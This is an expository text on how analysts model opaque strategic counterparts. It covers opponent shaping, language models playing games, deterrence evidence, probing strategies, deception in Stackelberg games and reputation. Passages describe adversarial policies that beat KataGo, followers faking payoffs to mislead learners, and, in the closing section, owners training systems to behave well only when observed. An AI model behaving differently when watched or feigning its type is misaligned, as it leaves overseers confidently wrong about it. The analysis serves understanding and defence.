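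Both q and m start at 0.5. If the rival's policy were fixed, raising m to 0.6 would lower the firm's average weekly profit from $8,625 to $8,450. But a higher m also makes posting High more profitable for the rival. If the rival changes q by 0.05 for every $1,000 of slope, where the slope is the rate at which its weekly profit rises with q, it moves to q = 0.55 when m = 0.5 and to q = 0.59 when m = 0.6. After that one adjustment, raising m is more profitable for the firm, which earns about $9,039 a week with m = 0.6 and $8,974 with m = 0.5.

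*Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2017), by Foerster and colleagues, turns this into a training method called LOLA. Ordinary learners improve their policy against the other player's current policy. A LOLA learner chooses its own parameters θ¹ to maximise

$$V^1(\theta^1,\ \theta^2+\Delta\theta^2), \qquad \Delta\theta^2=\eta\,\nabla_{\theta^2}V^2(\theta^1,\theta^2).$$

V¹ and V² are the two players' expected payoffs, θ¹ holds the LOLA learner's parameters, θ² holds the other player's, and η is the other player's learning rate. Δθ² is the next step an ordinary learner would take to raise its own payoff. That step depends on θ¹, so the LOLA learner can account for how its own policy changes what the other player learns. Earlier methods also predicted the other player's next step, but they only found the best response to it. Influencing that step is called opponent shaping.

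*Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022) describes how two LOLA agents learn to play something close to tit-for-tat and cooperate in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. LOLA normally needs the other player's parameters, which an outsider facing an opaque policy does not have, but Foerster and colleagues also gave a version that estimates those parameters with an opponent model.

LOLA assumes that the other player is an ordinary learner that is not trying to shape anyone, a mistake similar to the one in the table of levels. This assumption is false when two LOLA agents meet. *COLA* (2022) calls the resulting behaviour "arrogant", since each agent expects to shape the other without adapting in return. LOLA can also move away from stable outcomes where learning ought to stop.

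Later methods address different weaknesses of LOLA. Consistent LOLA (COLA) looks for learning rules under which each agent's assumption about the other is correct. Stable opponent shaping (SOS) blends LOLA with a more cautious method with strong convergence guarantees. Proximal LOLA (POLA) makes the result depend less on how a network's parameters encode its policy. *LOQA* (2024) assumes that the other player chooses actions according to the actions' estimated long-run value.

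All these methods require the counterpart to learn from the interaction. If a patrol drone's weights stay fixed between updates, its policy won't change in response to the boats it meets this week, but its owner may later retrain it on data from those encounters. The analysts would then need to know what data the owner uses and how often the owner retrains the policy, and they can't see either in the drone's behaviour.

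### How well language models do it

A modeller who faces a language model needs to know whether it forms beliefs about others or just picks up on simple patterns in their play. The model's good results cannot settle this, because in a game with two actions, any forecast on the right side of one half leads to the right choice, however inaccurate it is.

Xie and colleagues separated the two by having models play hide-and-seek against programs whose beliefs the researchers could read directly. In each round, both players choose one of two actions. If the actions match, the seeker gains a point and the hider loses one, and if they differ, the reverse happens. Some opponents repeated winning moves or favoured one action. The others reasoned at one of three depths. The simplest learned how often the other player chose each action, and the deeper ones modelled the other player as a learner. The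 main tests used 20 matches of 50 rounds.

Larger models did not do better against the deepest of these opponents. Qwen2.5, an open-weight model from Alibaba, averaged −4.9 points a match as seeker with 3 billion parameters and −13.0 with 72 billion. As hider, the two versions averaged −11.1 and −16.1. A player tossing a fair coin would average zero against any opponent, so these models lost because they were predictable.

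Training improved the models' play but did not make their beliefs accurate. After training on examples of good moves, the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 went from losing 13.5 points a match as seeker to gaining 2.3, and its average loss as hider shrank from 14.4 points to 1.2. But when asked what its opponent expected it to do, the trained model gave answers that were further from the truth than a constant answer of one half.

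GPT-5.4 used information about an opponent well when given it, but was poor at inferring the opponent's beliefs from the history of play. Given the opponent's exact rules, it worked out the probability of the next action to within 0.001 in 52 of 54 cases. Without the rules, it had to infer the opponent's beliefs, and its error was about twice that of always answering one half. In a separate test, it picked the best action in 36 of 54 decisions when it relied on its own estimate of those beliefs and in 52 of 54 when given the correct ones. This is one more reason to keep the updating of beliefs explicit.

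The test of GPT-5.4 without the rules used 24 matches, the other two tests used only six each, and the study covers just one two-action game. GPT-5.4 was the strongest model in the study, which also included versions of Qwen3.6, Gemma 4, Llama 3.3 and GPT-OSS. OpenAI has since released more capable models, and these scores may not apply to them.

Notes on past play might help a model with that weak step. *Readable Minds* (Lin and Hou, 2026) tested this in Texas hold'em poker, with three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 at each table, over 20 sessions of up to 100 hands. The agents could keep a file of notes between hands in half the sessions and had a poker strategy guide in half, covering all four combinations. Another copy of the model then graded the notes from 0 (nothing about opponents) to 5 (reasoning about what an opponent thinks of the agent that wrote them).

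Agents with notes reached levels 3 to 5. They usually began with labels such as "aggressive player" in the first seven hands, and by hand 20 some were reasoning about how an opponent saw them. One wrote, "He knows I'm tight so my bluffs will get through". The strategy guide barely affected the levels. Agents without notes scored 0 in all ten sessions.

That last result is weaker than it looks, because the grades came from the notes and the agents that scored 0 had been forbidden to keep any. They may have had opponent models that they never wrote down. The notes were also often wrong. Of 56 descriptions of opponents, 55.4% pointed in the right direction, which is not significantly better than chance, although the more emphatic descriptions did tend to concern players who were unusual. Keeping notes does seem to have changed how the agents played. Agents with notes followed a standard cautious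 strategy in 67% of their opening decisions, compared with 79% for agents that had the guide but no notes. But all the agents at a table had the same tools, so the experiment cannot show whether notes helped anyone win. Lin and Hou tested only one model as a player, Claude Sonnet 4, which dates from 2025.

*MINDGAMES* (2026) reports on a larger contest that did measure winning, held at the NeurIPS 2025 conference, in which 76 teams entered 944 agents and played 29,571 games. One of the four games was Colonel Blotto, in which two players secretly divide their troops among several battlefields and the larger force wins each field. Like the channel game, it rewards guessing what the other side expects. The others were a three-player prisoner's dilemma with discussion between rounds, the word game Codenames, and Secret Mafia, in which a hidden minority tries to avoid being found out.

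Training on the games mattered more than model size. In the division that allowed any model, Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model that one team had trained by reinforcement learning, won across the first three games. It finished ahead of GPT-5, which its team had only prompted. In Colonel Blotto, a network with 6.8 million parameters, thousands of times smaller than most language models, won 78.4% of its games after learning from language models.

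Adding memory often made an untrained agent worse. One team gave its Secret Mafia agent a layer for remembering and deducing, and the agent's win rate fell from 25% to 16.7%. After the team trained the same design on games played by a stronger model, the rate rose to 45%. Agents were also better at playing a hidden role than at detecting who had one. Another team raised its agents' win rate as villagers, who have to identify the hidden players, from 16% to 60%, while its agents on the hidden side were already winning about 90% of their games.

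In the final stage, half of the Secret Mafia games included at least one error, such as an invalid move, so an agent could climb the rankings by outlasting opponents who broke the rules. The prisoner's dilemma games had no errors and 8.5% of Colonel Blotto games had at least one, so the rankings for those two games are a better guide to strategic skill. The competition ran in 2025, so even its strongest entries are older than GPT-5.4.

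## What ordinary behaviour hides, and how to probe for it

A modeller can forecast every move a counterpart makes and still be wrong about its policy, because the record covers only situations that arose in play. Mistakes about what the counterpart would do in other situations, such as taking a Copier for an Avenger, can last indefinitely and still affect what the modeller does every day.

### Beliefs that nothing contradicts

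Suppose the firm and its rival both post High every week, and each is sure that the other is an Avenger. Given that belief, each does best to stay at High. Both are wrong. Each would go on posting High whatever the other did, so either could earn 14 a week instead of 10 by cutting its price. Neither tries, so neither ever sees a price that would show it was wrong.

Game theorists call this a self-confirming equilibrium. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Levine and Fudenberg, 1993) defines it by two conditions: each player's strategy is a best response to its beliefs, and those beliefs are correct along the path of play, though they may be wrong anywhere else. An ordinary equilibrium is stricter, because each strategy must be a best response to what the other side would really do, and the two High prices don't meet this condition.

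Fudenberg and Levine (2009), in *Self-confirming equilibrium and the Lucas critique*, call false beliefs about off-path play "superstitions". They trace to such beliefs the economist Robert Lucas's warning that patterns in past economic data can break down when a government changes its policy to exploit them. A government that acts on such a belief soon learns that the belief was false. The firm never learns this, because its fear keeps it from taking the one action that would test its belief. An exaggerated fear of an opaque policy can therefore last longer than an exaggerated hope, which is tested when someone acts on it.

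### Threats that work leave no trace

When a threat works, the other side avoids triggering the threatened response. Years without retaliation are therefore consistent with a system that would have retaliated against every provocation and with one that would never have retaliated.

Crises show what happens when somebody challenges a threat, but the challengers are self-selected. Fearon (2002), in *Selection Effects and Deterrence*, uses this point to explain a dispute among political scientists. Paul Huth and Bruce Russett collected 58 crises in which one state threatened to defend another against attack, and judged that the threat succeeded in 34. Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein accepted only 10 of these as real tests of deterrence, with at most two successes. They concluded that psychological biases make leaders in a crisis ignore threats.

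Lebow and Stein excluded cases in which the threats did not look credible. Fearon argues that excluding them would raise the failure rate even if every leader were rational. A challenger facing a defender with a strong reputation starts a crisis only if it wants the prize badly, and it is then unlikely to back down when the defender repeats the threat.

Suppose 100 captains each want to take a boat through a patrolled strait. The table shows what they do if the patrol has a strong reputation for stopping boats and if it has a weak one. In both cases, the patrol warns every boat that enters.

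| Captains | Number | Strong reputation | Weak reputation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mildly interested | 40 | stay away | turn back when warned |
| Keen | 30 | stay away | go on |
| Very keen | 10 | turn back when warned | go on |
| Desperate | 20 | go on | go on |

The patrol with the weak reputation warns 100 boats and turns back 40. The patrol with the strong reputation warns 30 and turns back 10, but it keeps out 80 in total, 70 of them without a warning. An analyst who had only the record of warnings would rate the weak patrol as the better deterrent, because it turned back 40% of the boats it warned and the strong patrol turned back 33%.

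Selection also distorts the record of a single system. Suppose a patrol responds to 90% of incursions in clear weather and 20% in fog, and smugglers who know this make nine out of ten crossings in fog. The recorded response rate is then 27%, and a captain who relied on it would badly underestimate the risk of crossing on a clear day.

Researchers have tried to correct for the bias. Signorino and Tarar (2006) fitted a statistical model that includes both sides' choices, and it reproduces over 96% of potential attackers' actions and over 93% of crisis outcomes. They found that, contrary to what earlier methods assumed, the chance that deterrence succeeds does not steadily rise or fall with many of the usual variables. *Conceptual and selection bias issues in deterrence* used a new set of cases from 1895 to 1985, counted compromise as a middle outcome, and found alliances to be a more reliable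 predictor than relative power. These corrections require data on many crises, and an automated system may never have been in any.

### How much silence is worth

A quiet record does limit how often a system can be reacting. If the chance of a reaction on any one day is p, the chance of n quiet days in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which a record that quiet would have only a 5% chance:

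$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 20, which is 2.996. Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends it to surgeons reporting a series of operations without complications, but only for more than 30 cases. After 100 operations without a death, a surgeon can claim only that the risk of death is probably below 3%.

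After 300 days without an armed response, the patrol analysts can put an upper bound of 1% on the daily chance of one. But a system that responds on 1% of days has a 97% chance of responding at least once in the next year. To put a 1% bound on the chance over a whole year with the same confidence, they would need about 109,000 days without a response, or nearly 300 years.

Prior beliefs matter a great deal when the count is zero. The usual formula for a margin of error fails here because it gives a margin of zero. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, by Winkler, Smith and Fryback, examines what a prior can contribute in such cases. After 300 days without a reaction, an analyst who began by treating every daily rate as equally likely puts the chance of a reaction tomorrow at 1/302, or 0.33%. An analyst who also gives full credit to 1,000 quiet days from the same developer's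 other systems puts it at 1/1,302, or 0.08%. The 300 days don't show whether that credit is justified.

The bound also assumes that the days are independent and that the future resembles the past. If the owner retrained the system on day 200, only the last 100 days count and the bound rises to 3%. If 12 of the 300 days fell during military alerts, the bound for an alert day is 22%. If none of the 300 days included an attack on the owner's territory, the record gives no bound for such a day. GPT-5.2's restraint in Payne's open-ended crisis games was likewise a poor predictor of its behaviour in the games with deadlines.

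### Rules that wait for one sequence

If a policy reacts to a particular history, a long uneventful record can be almost worthless as evidence. Suppose boats can cross at any of four points, and the patrol sends a warship instead of a drone after one particular sequence of six crossings. There are 4⁶ = 4,096 possible sequences. If the boats picked their crossing points at random, 1,000 crossings would miss the trigger nearly four times in five. Repeating one harmless sequence a thousand times would show nothing about the other 4,095.

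A planned order is more efficient than a random one. A de Bruijn sequence, for example, is a list of 4,101 crossings in which every possible run of six appears exactly once. At one crossing a day, it would take about eleven years to complete. If the rule also depended on whether each crossing was by day or by night, there would be 262,144 runs of six to try.

The search is easier if the modeller can assume that the counterpart is a simple machine. *Learning Models of Intelligent Agents* (Carmel and Markovitch, 1996) models opponents as finite automata. An automaton has a fixed number of internal states, an action for each state, and a rule that picks the next state from the other side's move. The Copier has two states, High and Low, and moves to whichever the firm has just posted. The Avenger has the same two states but never leaves Low. The paper gives an algorithm that infers an opponent's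 automaton from its record, and a method for finding the best strategy against it. Carmel and Markovitch's *Exploration and Adaptation in Multiagent Systems* (1997) reported that deliberate exploration significantly improved a player that learns such models in the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

Some automata defeat this approach. Mor, Goldman and Rosenschein (1996), in *Learn Your Opponent's Strategy (in Polynomial Time)!*, construct one in which half the states form a cycle that gives the learner high payoffs if it makes the right moves. Any wrong move sends the learner to the other half, where it is punished until it plays one specific, randomly chosen string of moves. With ten states in each half, a learner that knows nothing about the automaton has a 1 in 1,024 chance of completing the cycle without a mistake, and the string that ends the punishment is one of 1,024 possible strings. The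 expected learning time grows exponentially with the number of states.

They also define a class of simple automata, which achieve a given pair of payoffs with as few states, and as few changes between kinds of state, as possible. Fewer than 24Q³ of these have Q states, which is 192,000 for 20 states, so a learner can identify the right one in a reasonable time. An owner who wants rivals to cooperate has a reason to choose a simple automaton, because rivals can't return to cooperation if they can't work out how to end the punishment. That reason doesn't apply to rules a learned system acquires by accident, so those rules may not be simple.

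The Avenger is simple, but finding out how it behaves means giving up a lot of payoff. *Online Multiagent Learning against Memory Bounded Adversaries* (Chakraborty and Stone, 2008) studies opponents that respond only to the last k rounds. With two actions on each side there are 4ᵏ possible histories, which is again 4,096 for six rounds. The paper's algorithm assumes that any history it has not yet seen will bring the best possible payoff, so it seeks out new ones.

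No algorithm can play optimally against both the Avenger and an opponent that always cooperates. The learner can only tell them apart by defecting, and after one defection an Avenger never cooperates again. The learner therefore needs a restart, meaning a new opponent of the same kind with no memory of the defection. Chakraborty and Stone point to online auctions, where the same pool of bidders returns for each new item. Software that runs in many copies also allows restarts, provided the copies don't share what they remember. A later algorithm from Chakraborty and Stone, CMLeS, adds a safety guarantee, so an unfamiliar opponent can't push the learner far below the payoff it could secure by itself.

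### Weaknesses in superhuman Go programs

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* describes a program trained against KataGo in 2022. The program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although it lost to human amateurs. KataGo had learned by playing against itself, so it had presumably met few of the ring positions that the attack relies on.

To find the weakness, the attacking program needed a copy of KataGo that it could play without limit and query during its own search. Exploiting the weakness took much less access, since the attack also worked on other strong Go programs that the attacker had never trained against, even when a person played it.

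To defend against the attack, KataGo's developers added ring positions to its training. In 2024 Tom Tseng, Adam Gleave and colleagues, most of them from the original team, tested three defences: training the program on positions that people had constructed, training it repeatedly against new attackers, and using a different kind of neural network. Some stopped the old attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all three, mostly with new versions of the ring.

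These results concern Go programs from 2022 to 2024, but they suggest that an off-path weakness can survive retraining. An analyst who knows of such a weakness in an adversary's old system should still assign a substantial probability to its being in the new system, even if the new system passes the original test.

### Recovering a program by playing against it

*RevengeBench*, from June 2026, measures how much of a hidden policy language models can reconstruct by watching it play and experimenting on it. The hidden policies are 75 programs that language models had written for programming tournaments in five games: BattleSnake, Halite, poker, RoboCode and RobotRumble. From about 15,000 files, the researchers kept 40 working and varied programs per game and used the 15 strongest of each 40 as targets.

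Each of twelve models started with a basic program and had five rounds to turn it into a copy of the target. In each round, the model received records of 20 new games between the target and other programs, along with the cases where its current copy would have acted differently from the target. It could also write up to five probes, which were opponents designed to draw out informative behaviour. The model could not place the target directly in a chosen situation, so a probe had to bring that situation about through play.

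Each copy's score, from 0 to 1, measured how far its actions were from the target's in the same situations. In poker, betting 90 chips when the target bets 100 counts as a small error and folding counts as a large one. The best model, GPT-5, closed 72% of the distance between the basic program and the target, and the weakest, GPT-oss-120b, closed 34%. GPT-5.5 closed 83% in a separate test with better tools and more time to reason. Complete recovery was rare, and no model in the main test copied more than 7 of the 75 targets almost exactly. Stronger players were no harder to copy than weaker ones.

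Probing helped less than one might expect. The table shows the average distance from the target (lower is better) for the four models tested both ways. Picking five programs at random from the pool and keeping the closest gives 0.35.

| Model | Watching only | Watching and probing |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro | 0.26 | 0.20 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.22 | 0.23 |

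Probing helped in 16 of the 20 combinations of model and game, but the average gain was only 0.013. The quality of the probes mattered. In BattleSnake, where snakes compete for food on a grid, GPT-5 wrote an opponent that avoided walls and so survived long enough to put the target in many different situations, while GPT-5.4-mini often submitted opponents that did nothing. Some models also wasted probes on code that crashed.

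The scoring may understate the value of probing. The researchers tested the copies in games between the target and opponents from the regular pool, the same kind of games the copies had watched. Learning how the target behaves in some rare situation would have barely improved a copy's score. The scores therefore measure how well watching and probing recover ordinary behaviour, and a copy could score very well but miss a hidden trigger like the patrol's.

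The researchers also tested whether an imperfect copy of an opponent's code helps a player win. Five models wrote programs to beat a target, given the rules alone, the recovered code or the true code. All five won more often with the recovered code than with the rules alone, and more often still with the true code. Weaker models gained the most, while strong ones caught up over the five rounds even without the code by learning from their game results. Part of that pattern comes from how the gain is measured. The baseline is the win rate without code, so a run that happens to go badly without code makes the gain look larger. The researchers also used only the five best-recovered targets in each of four games, so the benefit would probably be smaller for a typical copy.

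Most models had only one attempt at each target. When Gemma 4 31B made five, its results were consistent in poker and BattleSnake but varied a lot in the other three games, so small differences between models in those games may be noise. The attempts were inexpensive. One by Gemma 4 31B cost about six cents and closed half the distance, and one by the most expensive model cost about $13.

The hidden programs were also easier to study than a real adversary's system. They were between 29 and 443 lines long, none was a neural network, and none learned, concealed its strategy or reacted to being probed. A short program often follows a few rules that a language model can guess from some examples. KataGo's weakness was not a rule anybody had written, so a method that looks for readable code might never have found it.

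### Choosing a probe

Since a modeller can rarely try everything, it has to decide which probe is worth making. One measure is how much the response is expected to reduce the uncertainty about the counterpart's type:

$$I = H(\theta) - \sum_{o}\Pr(o)\,H(\theta \mid o), \qquad H(\theta) = -\sum_{\theta}\Pr(\theta)\log_2 \Pr(\theta).$$

H is the uncertainty in bits, o is a possible response, and H(θ | o) is the uncertainty that would remain after seeing o. Suppose the patrol analysts assign a probability of 0.5 to Guard, 0.2 to Photograph, and 0.3 to the habit of answering only boats on the usual route. Their uncertainty is then 1.49 bits.

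| Probe | Guard | Photograph | Habit | Expected information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far from the platform, clear weather | nothing | drone | nothing | 0.72 bits |
| Near the platform on the usual route, fog | drone | nothing | drone | 0.72 bits |
| Near the platform by a new route, clear weather | drone | drone | nothing | 0.88 bits |

The new route is the best first probe because its result is the hardest to predict. If no drone comes, the analysts know that the policy is the habit. If one comes, either of the other probes will distinguish Guard from Photograph.

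Information is useful only if it could change a decision. Dearden, Friedman and Andre (1999), in *Model-Based Bayesian Exploration*, measure the benefit of exploring by the expected improvement in later decisions. By that standard, the pricing firm has little reason to find out whether its rival is a Copier or an Avenger, since posting High is the best policy against both. The difference would matter only if the firm might one day have to discount. The firm would gain much more from learning that the rival always posts High, because it could then charge Low every week and earn 14. Carmel and Markovitch (1998) keep a distribution over opponent models and value each action for both its long-run payoff and what it would reveal.

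A firm that thinks there is a 20% chance its rival always posts High can test this by posting Low for one week and High the next, while it waits for the response. If the rival always posts High, the firm switches to Low from the third week and earns $204,000 more over the year than it would without testing. If the rival is a Copier, the test costs $4,000. If it is an Avenger, the firm loses $254,000, because the rival posts Low for the rest of the year.

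When the other 80% is all Copier, the test gains $37,600 on average, and it would pay even if the chance of an always-High rival were only 2%. When the other 80% is all Avenger, the same test loses $162,400 on average and would pay only if that chance were above 55%. The test is equally informative in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from whether the firm can undo its effect.

Testing can become worthwhile if the firm can start afresh elsewhere. Suppose it competes with the same software in 50 towns of equal size, and the software keeps a separate history for each. The firm can test in one town and apply what it learns in the other 49. Testing against an Avenger then costs about $5,000 instead of $254,000, and the test is worth about $36,000 on average, even though the firm assigns the remaining 80% of its probability to Avenger. The firm has to be right about the separate histories,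 because a program that pooled them would punish it everywhere.

The other side may also take a probe for an attack. A probe is informative because it creates an unusual situation, and that situation is unusual for the other side too. Suppose the patrol's owner believes that one boat in a thousand is an attacker, that attackers always come by the new route, and that innocent boats come that way one time in a thousand. After seeing one boat on the new route, the owner should put the chance of an attack at about one half. Fearon describes the opening moves of a crisis, such as mobilising troops, as ways to test the other side's intentions and to communicate one's own. The other side can't easily tell which purpose a move serves.

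An automated counterpart can act on the misreading before anyone can correct it. Some probes may also trigger a permanent change, like the patrol's alert. Even a harmless probe can affect the policy later if the owner trains it on the encounter, and a counterpart may behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested.

Small, reversible probes reduce these risks. The price test that the Federal Trade Commission alleges Amazon ran was one such probe. A state can start with the mildest variation that would still distinguish between the types, and stop if the response is stronger than expected from any of them. It can also use events it did not cause, though it may have to wait years for a useful one. A fishing boat that strays onto the new route in clear weather gives the analysts the same information as their best probe, and the patrol's owner has no reason to connect the boat with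 them.

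## When the counterpart shapes its record to mislead

A probe is informative only if the counterpart responds as it would if it were not being observed. A counterpart that expects someone to learn from its responses may do better by acting like a different type. Methods that infer goals from behaviour are especially vulnerable to this, because they assume that every action serves the counterpart's real goal.

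### A poacher who poses as another type

Gan, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games*, give the example of a ranger who protects two conservation areas but can patrol only one at a time. A poacher picks one area to enter. The poacher's profits depend on black-market prices that the ranger doesn't know, so the ranger thinks the poacher is equally likely to be type A or type B. Each cell of the table gives the payoffs to the ranger, a type-A poacher and a type-B poacher, in that order.

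| | Poacher enters area 1 | Poacher enters area 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Ranger patrols area 1** | 1, −1, −1 | −1, 1/3, 1 |
| **Ranger patrols area 2** | −1, 3, 1 | 0.99, −1, −1 |

In a Stackelberg game, the leader settles on a strategy, and the follower sees it and then responds. Here the ranger leads by choosing how often to patrol each area. If the ranger patrols area 1 on a share x of days, a type-A poacher averages 3 − 4x by entering area 1 and 4x/3 − 1 by entering area 2, and these are equal at x = 3/4. Below that share, the poacher enters area 1, where the ranger catches more poachers as x rises, so the ranger does best with a share just under three-quarters. The ranger then averages about 0.5 and the poacher about 0. Against type B, the same reasoning gives a share of one half, and both sides average about 0.

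To learn the type, the ranger could patrol area 1 three days in five for a while. A type-A poacher earns more in area 1 and a type-B poacher earns more in area 2, so an honest poacher's choice reveals the type at once. But a type-A poacher can enter area 2 during the trial. The ranger then concludes that the poacher is type B and cuts the patrols of area 1 to one day in two. The type-A poacher returns to area 1 and earns an average of 1 a day instead of 0.

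The ranger can remove this temptation by changing the patrols meant for type B to cover area 1 on slightly more than half of days instead of slightly less. A real type-B poacher then enters area 2, which lowers the ranger's payoff by 0.005 a day. A type-A poacher posing as type B must also enter area 2, and loses a third of a point a day there.

| Poacher | Ranger's share of days in area 1 | Area entered | Ranger earns | Poacher earns |
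|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type A, honest | 3/4 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Type B, honest | just under 1/2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Type A posing as B | just under 1/2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Type B, after the change | just over 1/2 | 2 | −0.005 | 0 |
| Type A posing as B, after the change | just over 1/2 | 2 | −0.005 | −1/3 |

The ranger's average payoff across the two types is 0.25 if every poacher is honest, 0 if type A poses as type B, and 0.2475 after the change. A ranger who doesn't try to learn the type and uses the best single patrol for both also averages 0.

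The remedy assumes that a poacher who has posed as type B keeps behaving like type B. A type-A poacher could pass the trial, wait for the patrols to settle at just over one half and then enter area 1, earning almost 1 a day until the ranger noticed. The ranger therefore has to keep watching after the trial and switch to the type-A patrols as soon as the poacher's behaviour stops fitting type B.

In another of Gan and colleagues' games, a leader who ignores deception gets almost nothing, while one who allows for it gets half of the highest possible payoff. But deception can also help the leader. In a prisoner's dilemma where the leader moves first, a follower who pretends to prefer mutual cooperation can persuade the leader to cooperate. If the follower keeps up the pretence, both do better than if they had both defected.

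### Deceiving is easier to compute than guarding against deception

With two types, the ranger's remedy takes a few lines of arithmetic. Gan and colleagues proved that the general problem is NP-hard, which means that no efficient method solves every case unless P equals NP, which most computer scientists doubt. A leader can always secure at least 1/n of the best possible payoff, where n is the number of types, by planning for just one well-chosen type, but no efficient method can guarantee much more. The difficulty comes entirely from deception, because if followers are honest, the leader can quickly find the best strategy for each type separately.

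The result matters less when there are few types, because the problem can be solved efficiently for any fixed number of them. Three candidate policies for a patrol system, for example, are manageable. The problem also becomes easy if the leader can choose its plan for each type at random from several and uses only sets of plans under which no type gains by lying.

The follower has an easier task. *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games* (Birmpas, Gan and colleagues, 2020) proves that a follower can efficiently compute which fake payoffs to act on, even when it can choose from every possible payoff table. One of the paper's examples amounts to splitting a dollar. The leader proposes a split, and the follower can accept it or walk away with a fixed amount. If that amount is 10 cents and the leader knows it, the follower gets 10 cents, but if the follower consistently behaves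 as though it were 99 cents, the leader learns to offer 99 cents.

Checking whether the follower's responses are consistent may not expose the lie. Birmpas and colleagues note that some sets of responses could not come from any fixed payoffs and so might reveal a deceiver, but they also show that a follower can do just as well with a lie that passes the check. The lie cannot push the leader below the payoff it can guarantee itself whatever the follower does. The follower also has to know the leader's payoffs, so a state that conceals how much it values a stretch of sea makes it harder for the patrol's owner to work out which pretence to adopt.

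### Reputation as imitation

A counterpart can also pose as a type that always takes the same action, whatever happens. Economists call such a type a commitment type, and they explain many reputations as imitations of one. (An owner can instead bind itself openly, for example by handing the decision to a machine, but then observers have more than the record to go on.)

Suppose the patrol analysts give a probability of only 1% to the patrol being committed to answering every incursion. Manea (2016), in *Reputation*, sets out a short proof that the patrol can surprise them only a few times by answering. Call the small prior m, and let p₁, p₂ and so on be the probabilities that the analysts give to an answer before each incursion. A committed patrol answers for certain, so by the usual update each answer divides the probability of commitment by the probability of an answer. After t answers in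 a row,

$$\Pr(\text{committed}\mid t\text{ answers})=\frac{m}{p_1\,p_2\cdots p_t}\le 1.$$

A probability cannot exceed 1, so the product p₁p₂⋯p_t cannot fall below m. If k of the forecasts were p or lower, the product is at most pᵏ, and therefore pᵏ ≥ m. Taking logarithms, and reversing the inequality because ln p is negative, gives

$$k\le\frac{\ln m}{\ln p}.$$

With m = 0.01 and p = 0.5, the bound is 6.6, so the analysts can give an answer a probability of 50% or less at most six times. Each such answer at least doubles the probability of commitment. Six doublings raise it from 1% to 64%, and a seventh would raise it above 100%.

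The bound holds whatever the other types on the list would do. Lowering the prior from 1% to 0.1% raises it only from six surprises to nine. It rises much more if the analysts want to rate an answer as more than 90% likely, since a prior of 1% then allows up to 43 incursions at which they don't. The surprises can come at any time, so six early ones rule out later ones only if the bound is six.

The bound is the most an imitator has to give up to build a reputation. Mailath (2007), in *Reputation Effects*, uses a firm that chooses between high and low effort while each customer chooses between an expensive product and a cheap one. Suppose the firm is a restaurant that earns 2 from an expensive meal cooked with care and 3 from one cooked carelessly. A cheap meal earns it 0 with care and 1 without. Diners prefer the expensive meal only if they think care is more likely than not. In a single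 evening, the restaurant earns more by being careless whatever diners order, so they order the cheap meal and it earns 1.

Now suppose that diners see how earlier meals were cooked and give a 1% chance to a kitchen that always takes care. An ordinary restaurant that copies such a kitchen earns 0 on at most six evenings and 2 on all the others. If it values each evening at 99% of the one before, it averages at least 1.88, even if the six bad evenings come first. Drew Fudenberg and David Levine proved more generally in 1989 that a patient enough player gets almost as much in every equilibrium as if it could commit to a strategy in advance, provided that observers give some positive probability to a type that always plays that strategy.

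As with the Copier and the Avenger, good forecasts do not reveal the type. If an ordinary restaurant always takes care, diners still see a 1% chance that it is a committed one, and they lose nothing while the imitation lasts. But the restaurant may stop taking care when its reputation is worth less than the gain from abandoning it, for instance in the last week of its lease. In 1982 David Kreps, Paul Milgrom, John Roberts and Robert Wilson showed that a small chance of facing a tit-for-tat player can make rational players cooperate through most of a long, finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma, with cooperation breaking down near the end. Gemini 3 Pro's last-round defections fit this pattern, although we can't tell from the moves alone whether the reason is the same.

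### Why reputations fade under noisy observation

The restaurant could keep up the act indefinitely because diners saw every lapse. *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations* (Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson, 2003) studies observers who see only a noisy signal of each action. It proves that if the counterpart is an ordinary player, then in any equilibrium the observers eventually become almost certain of this. The proof requires that every signal can follow every action, that a long enough record would reveal any fixed behaviour, and that an ordinary player, if there were only one round, would not choose the action it pretends to be committed to.

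Suppose the analysts spot the patrol's drone 90% of the times it flies and mistakenly report one 10% of the times it doesn't. They consider two possibilities, that the patrol always flies or that it skips a tenth of its flights. Each incursion without a sighting multiplies the odds that it skips flights by 1.8. If the analysts were 90% sure that the patrol always flies, one such incursion lowers their confidence to 83%. If they were 99.99% sure, it lowers their confidence only to 99.98%, so a single skipped flight does less harm to an owner with a better reputation.

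An owner with an excellent reputation therefore has an incentive to skip a flight occasionally, and the evidence from these skipped flights accumulates. Over 200 incursions, a typical record from the second patrol is about 360 times as probable under that patrol as under the first. The analysts learn the truth because the owner saves fuel whenever a lapse would do it little harm.

Fudenberg and Levine's bound holds even when signals are noisy, and this is consistent with reputations eventually collapsing. The bound applies to a patient player's average payoff as calculated at the start, and a reputation that lasts a long time can produce that average and still collapse later. An analyst can't use the collapse theorem to predict when this will happen. Mailath reports a later proof that one deadline holds for every equilibrium of a given game, but the deadline may be far away if the owner is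 patient and the signals are poor.

Cripps and colleagues suggest that a reputation can last if something keeps renewing uncertainty about the type, such as a chance that the type changes. This applies to learned systems because their owners can replace them. An analyst who always allows for a recent replacement can never be 99.99% sure of the type, so every missed sighting still matters and the owner still has a reason to fly.

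### Records staged by an owner

An owner who wants to mislead can train a system to behave well in the situations that outsiders watch, or run one program during exercises and keep another for a crisis. A human force that tried this would need many people to cooperate for years, but with software the owner may need only a second set of weights and a few people who know about it. Analysts who update correctly on the behaviour they observe then grow more confident in a mistaken view of the system with each exercise.

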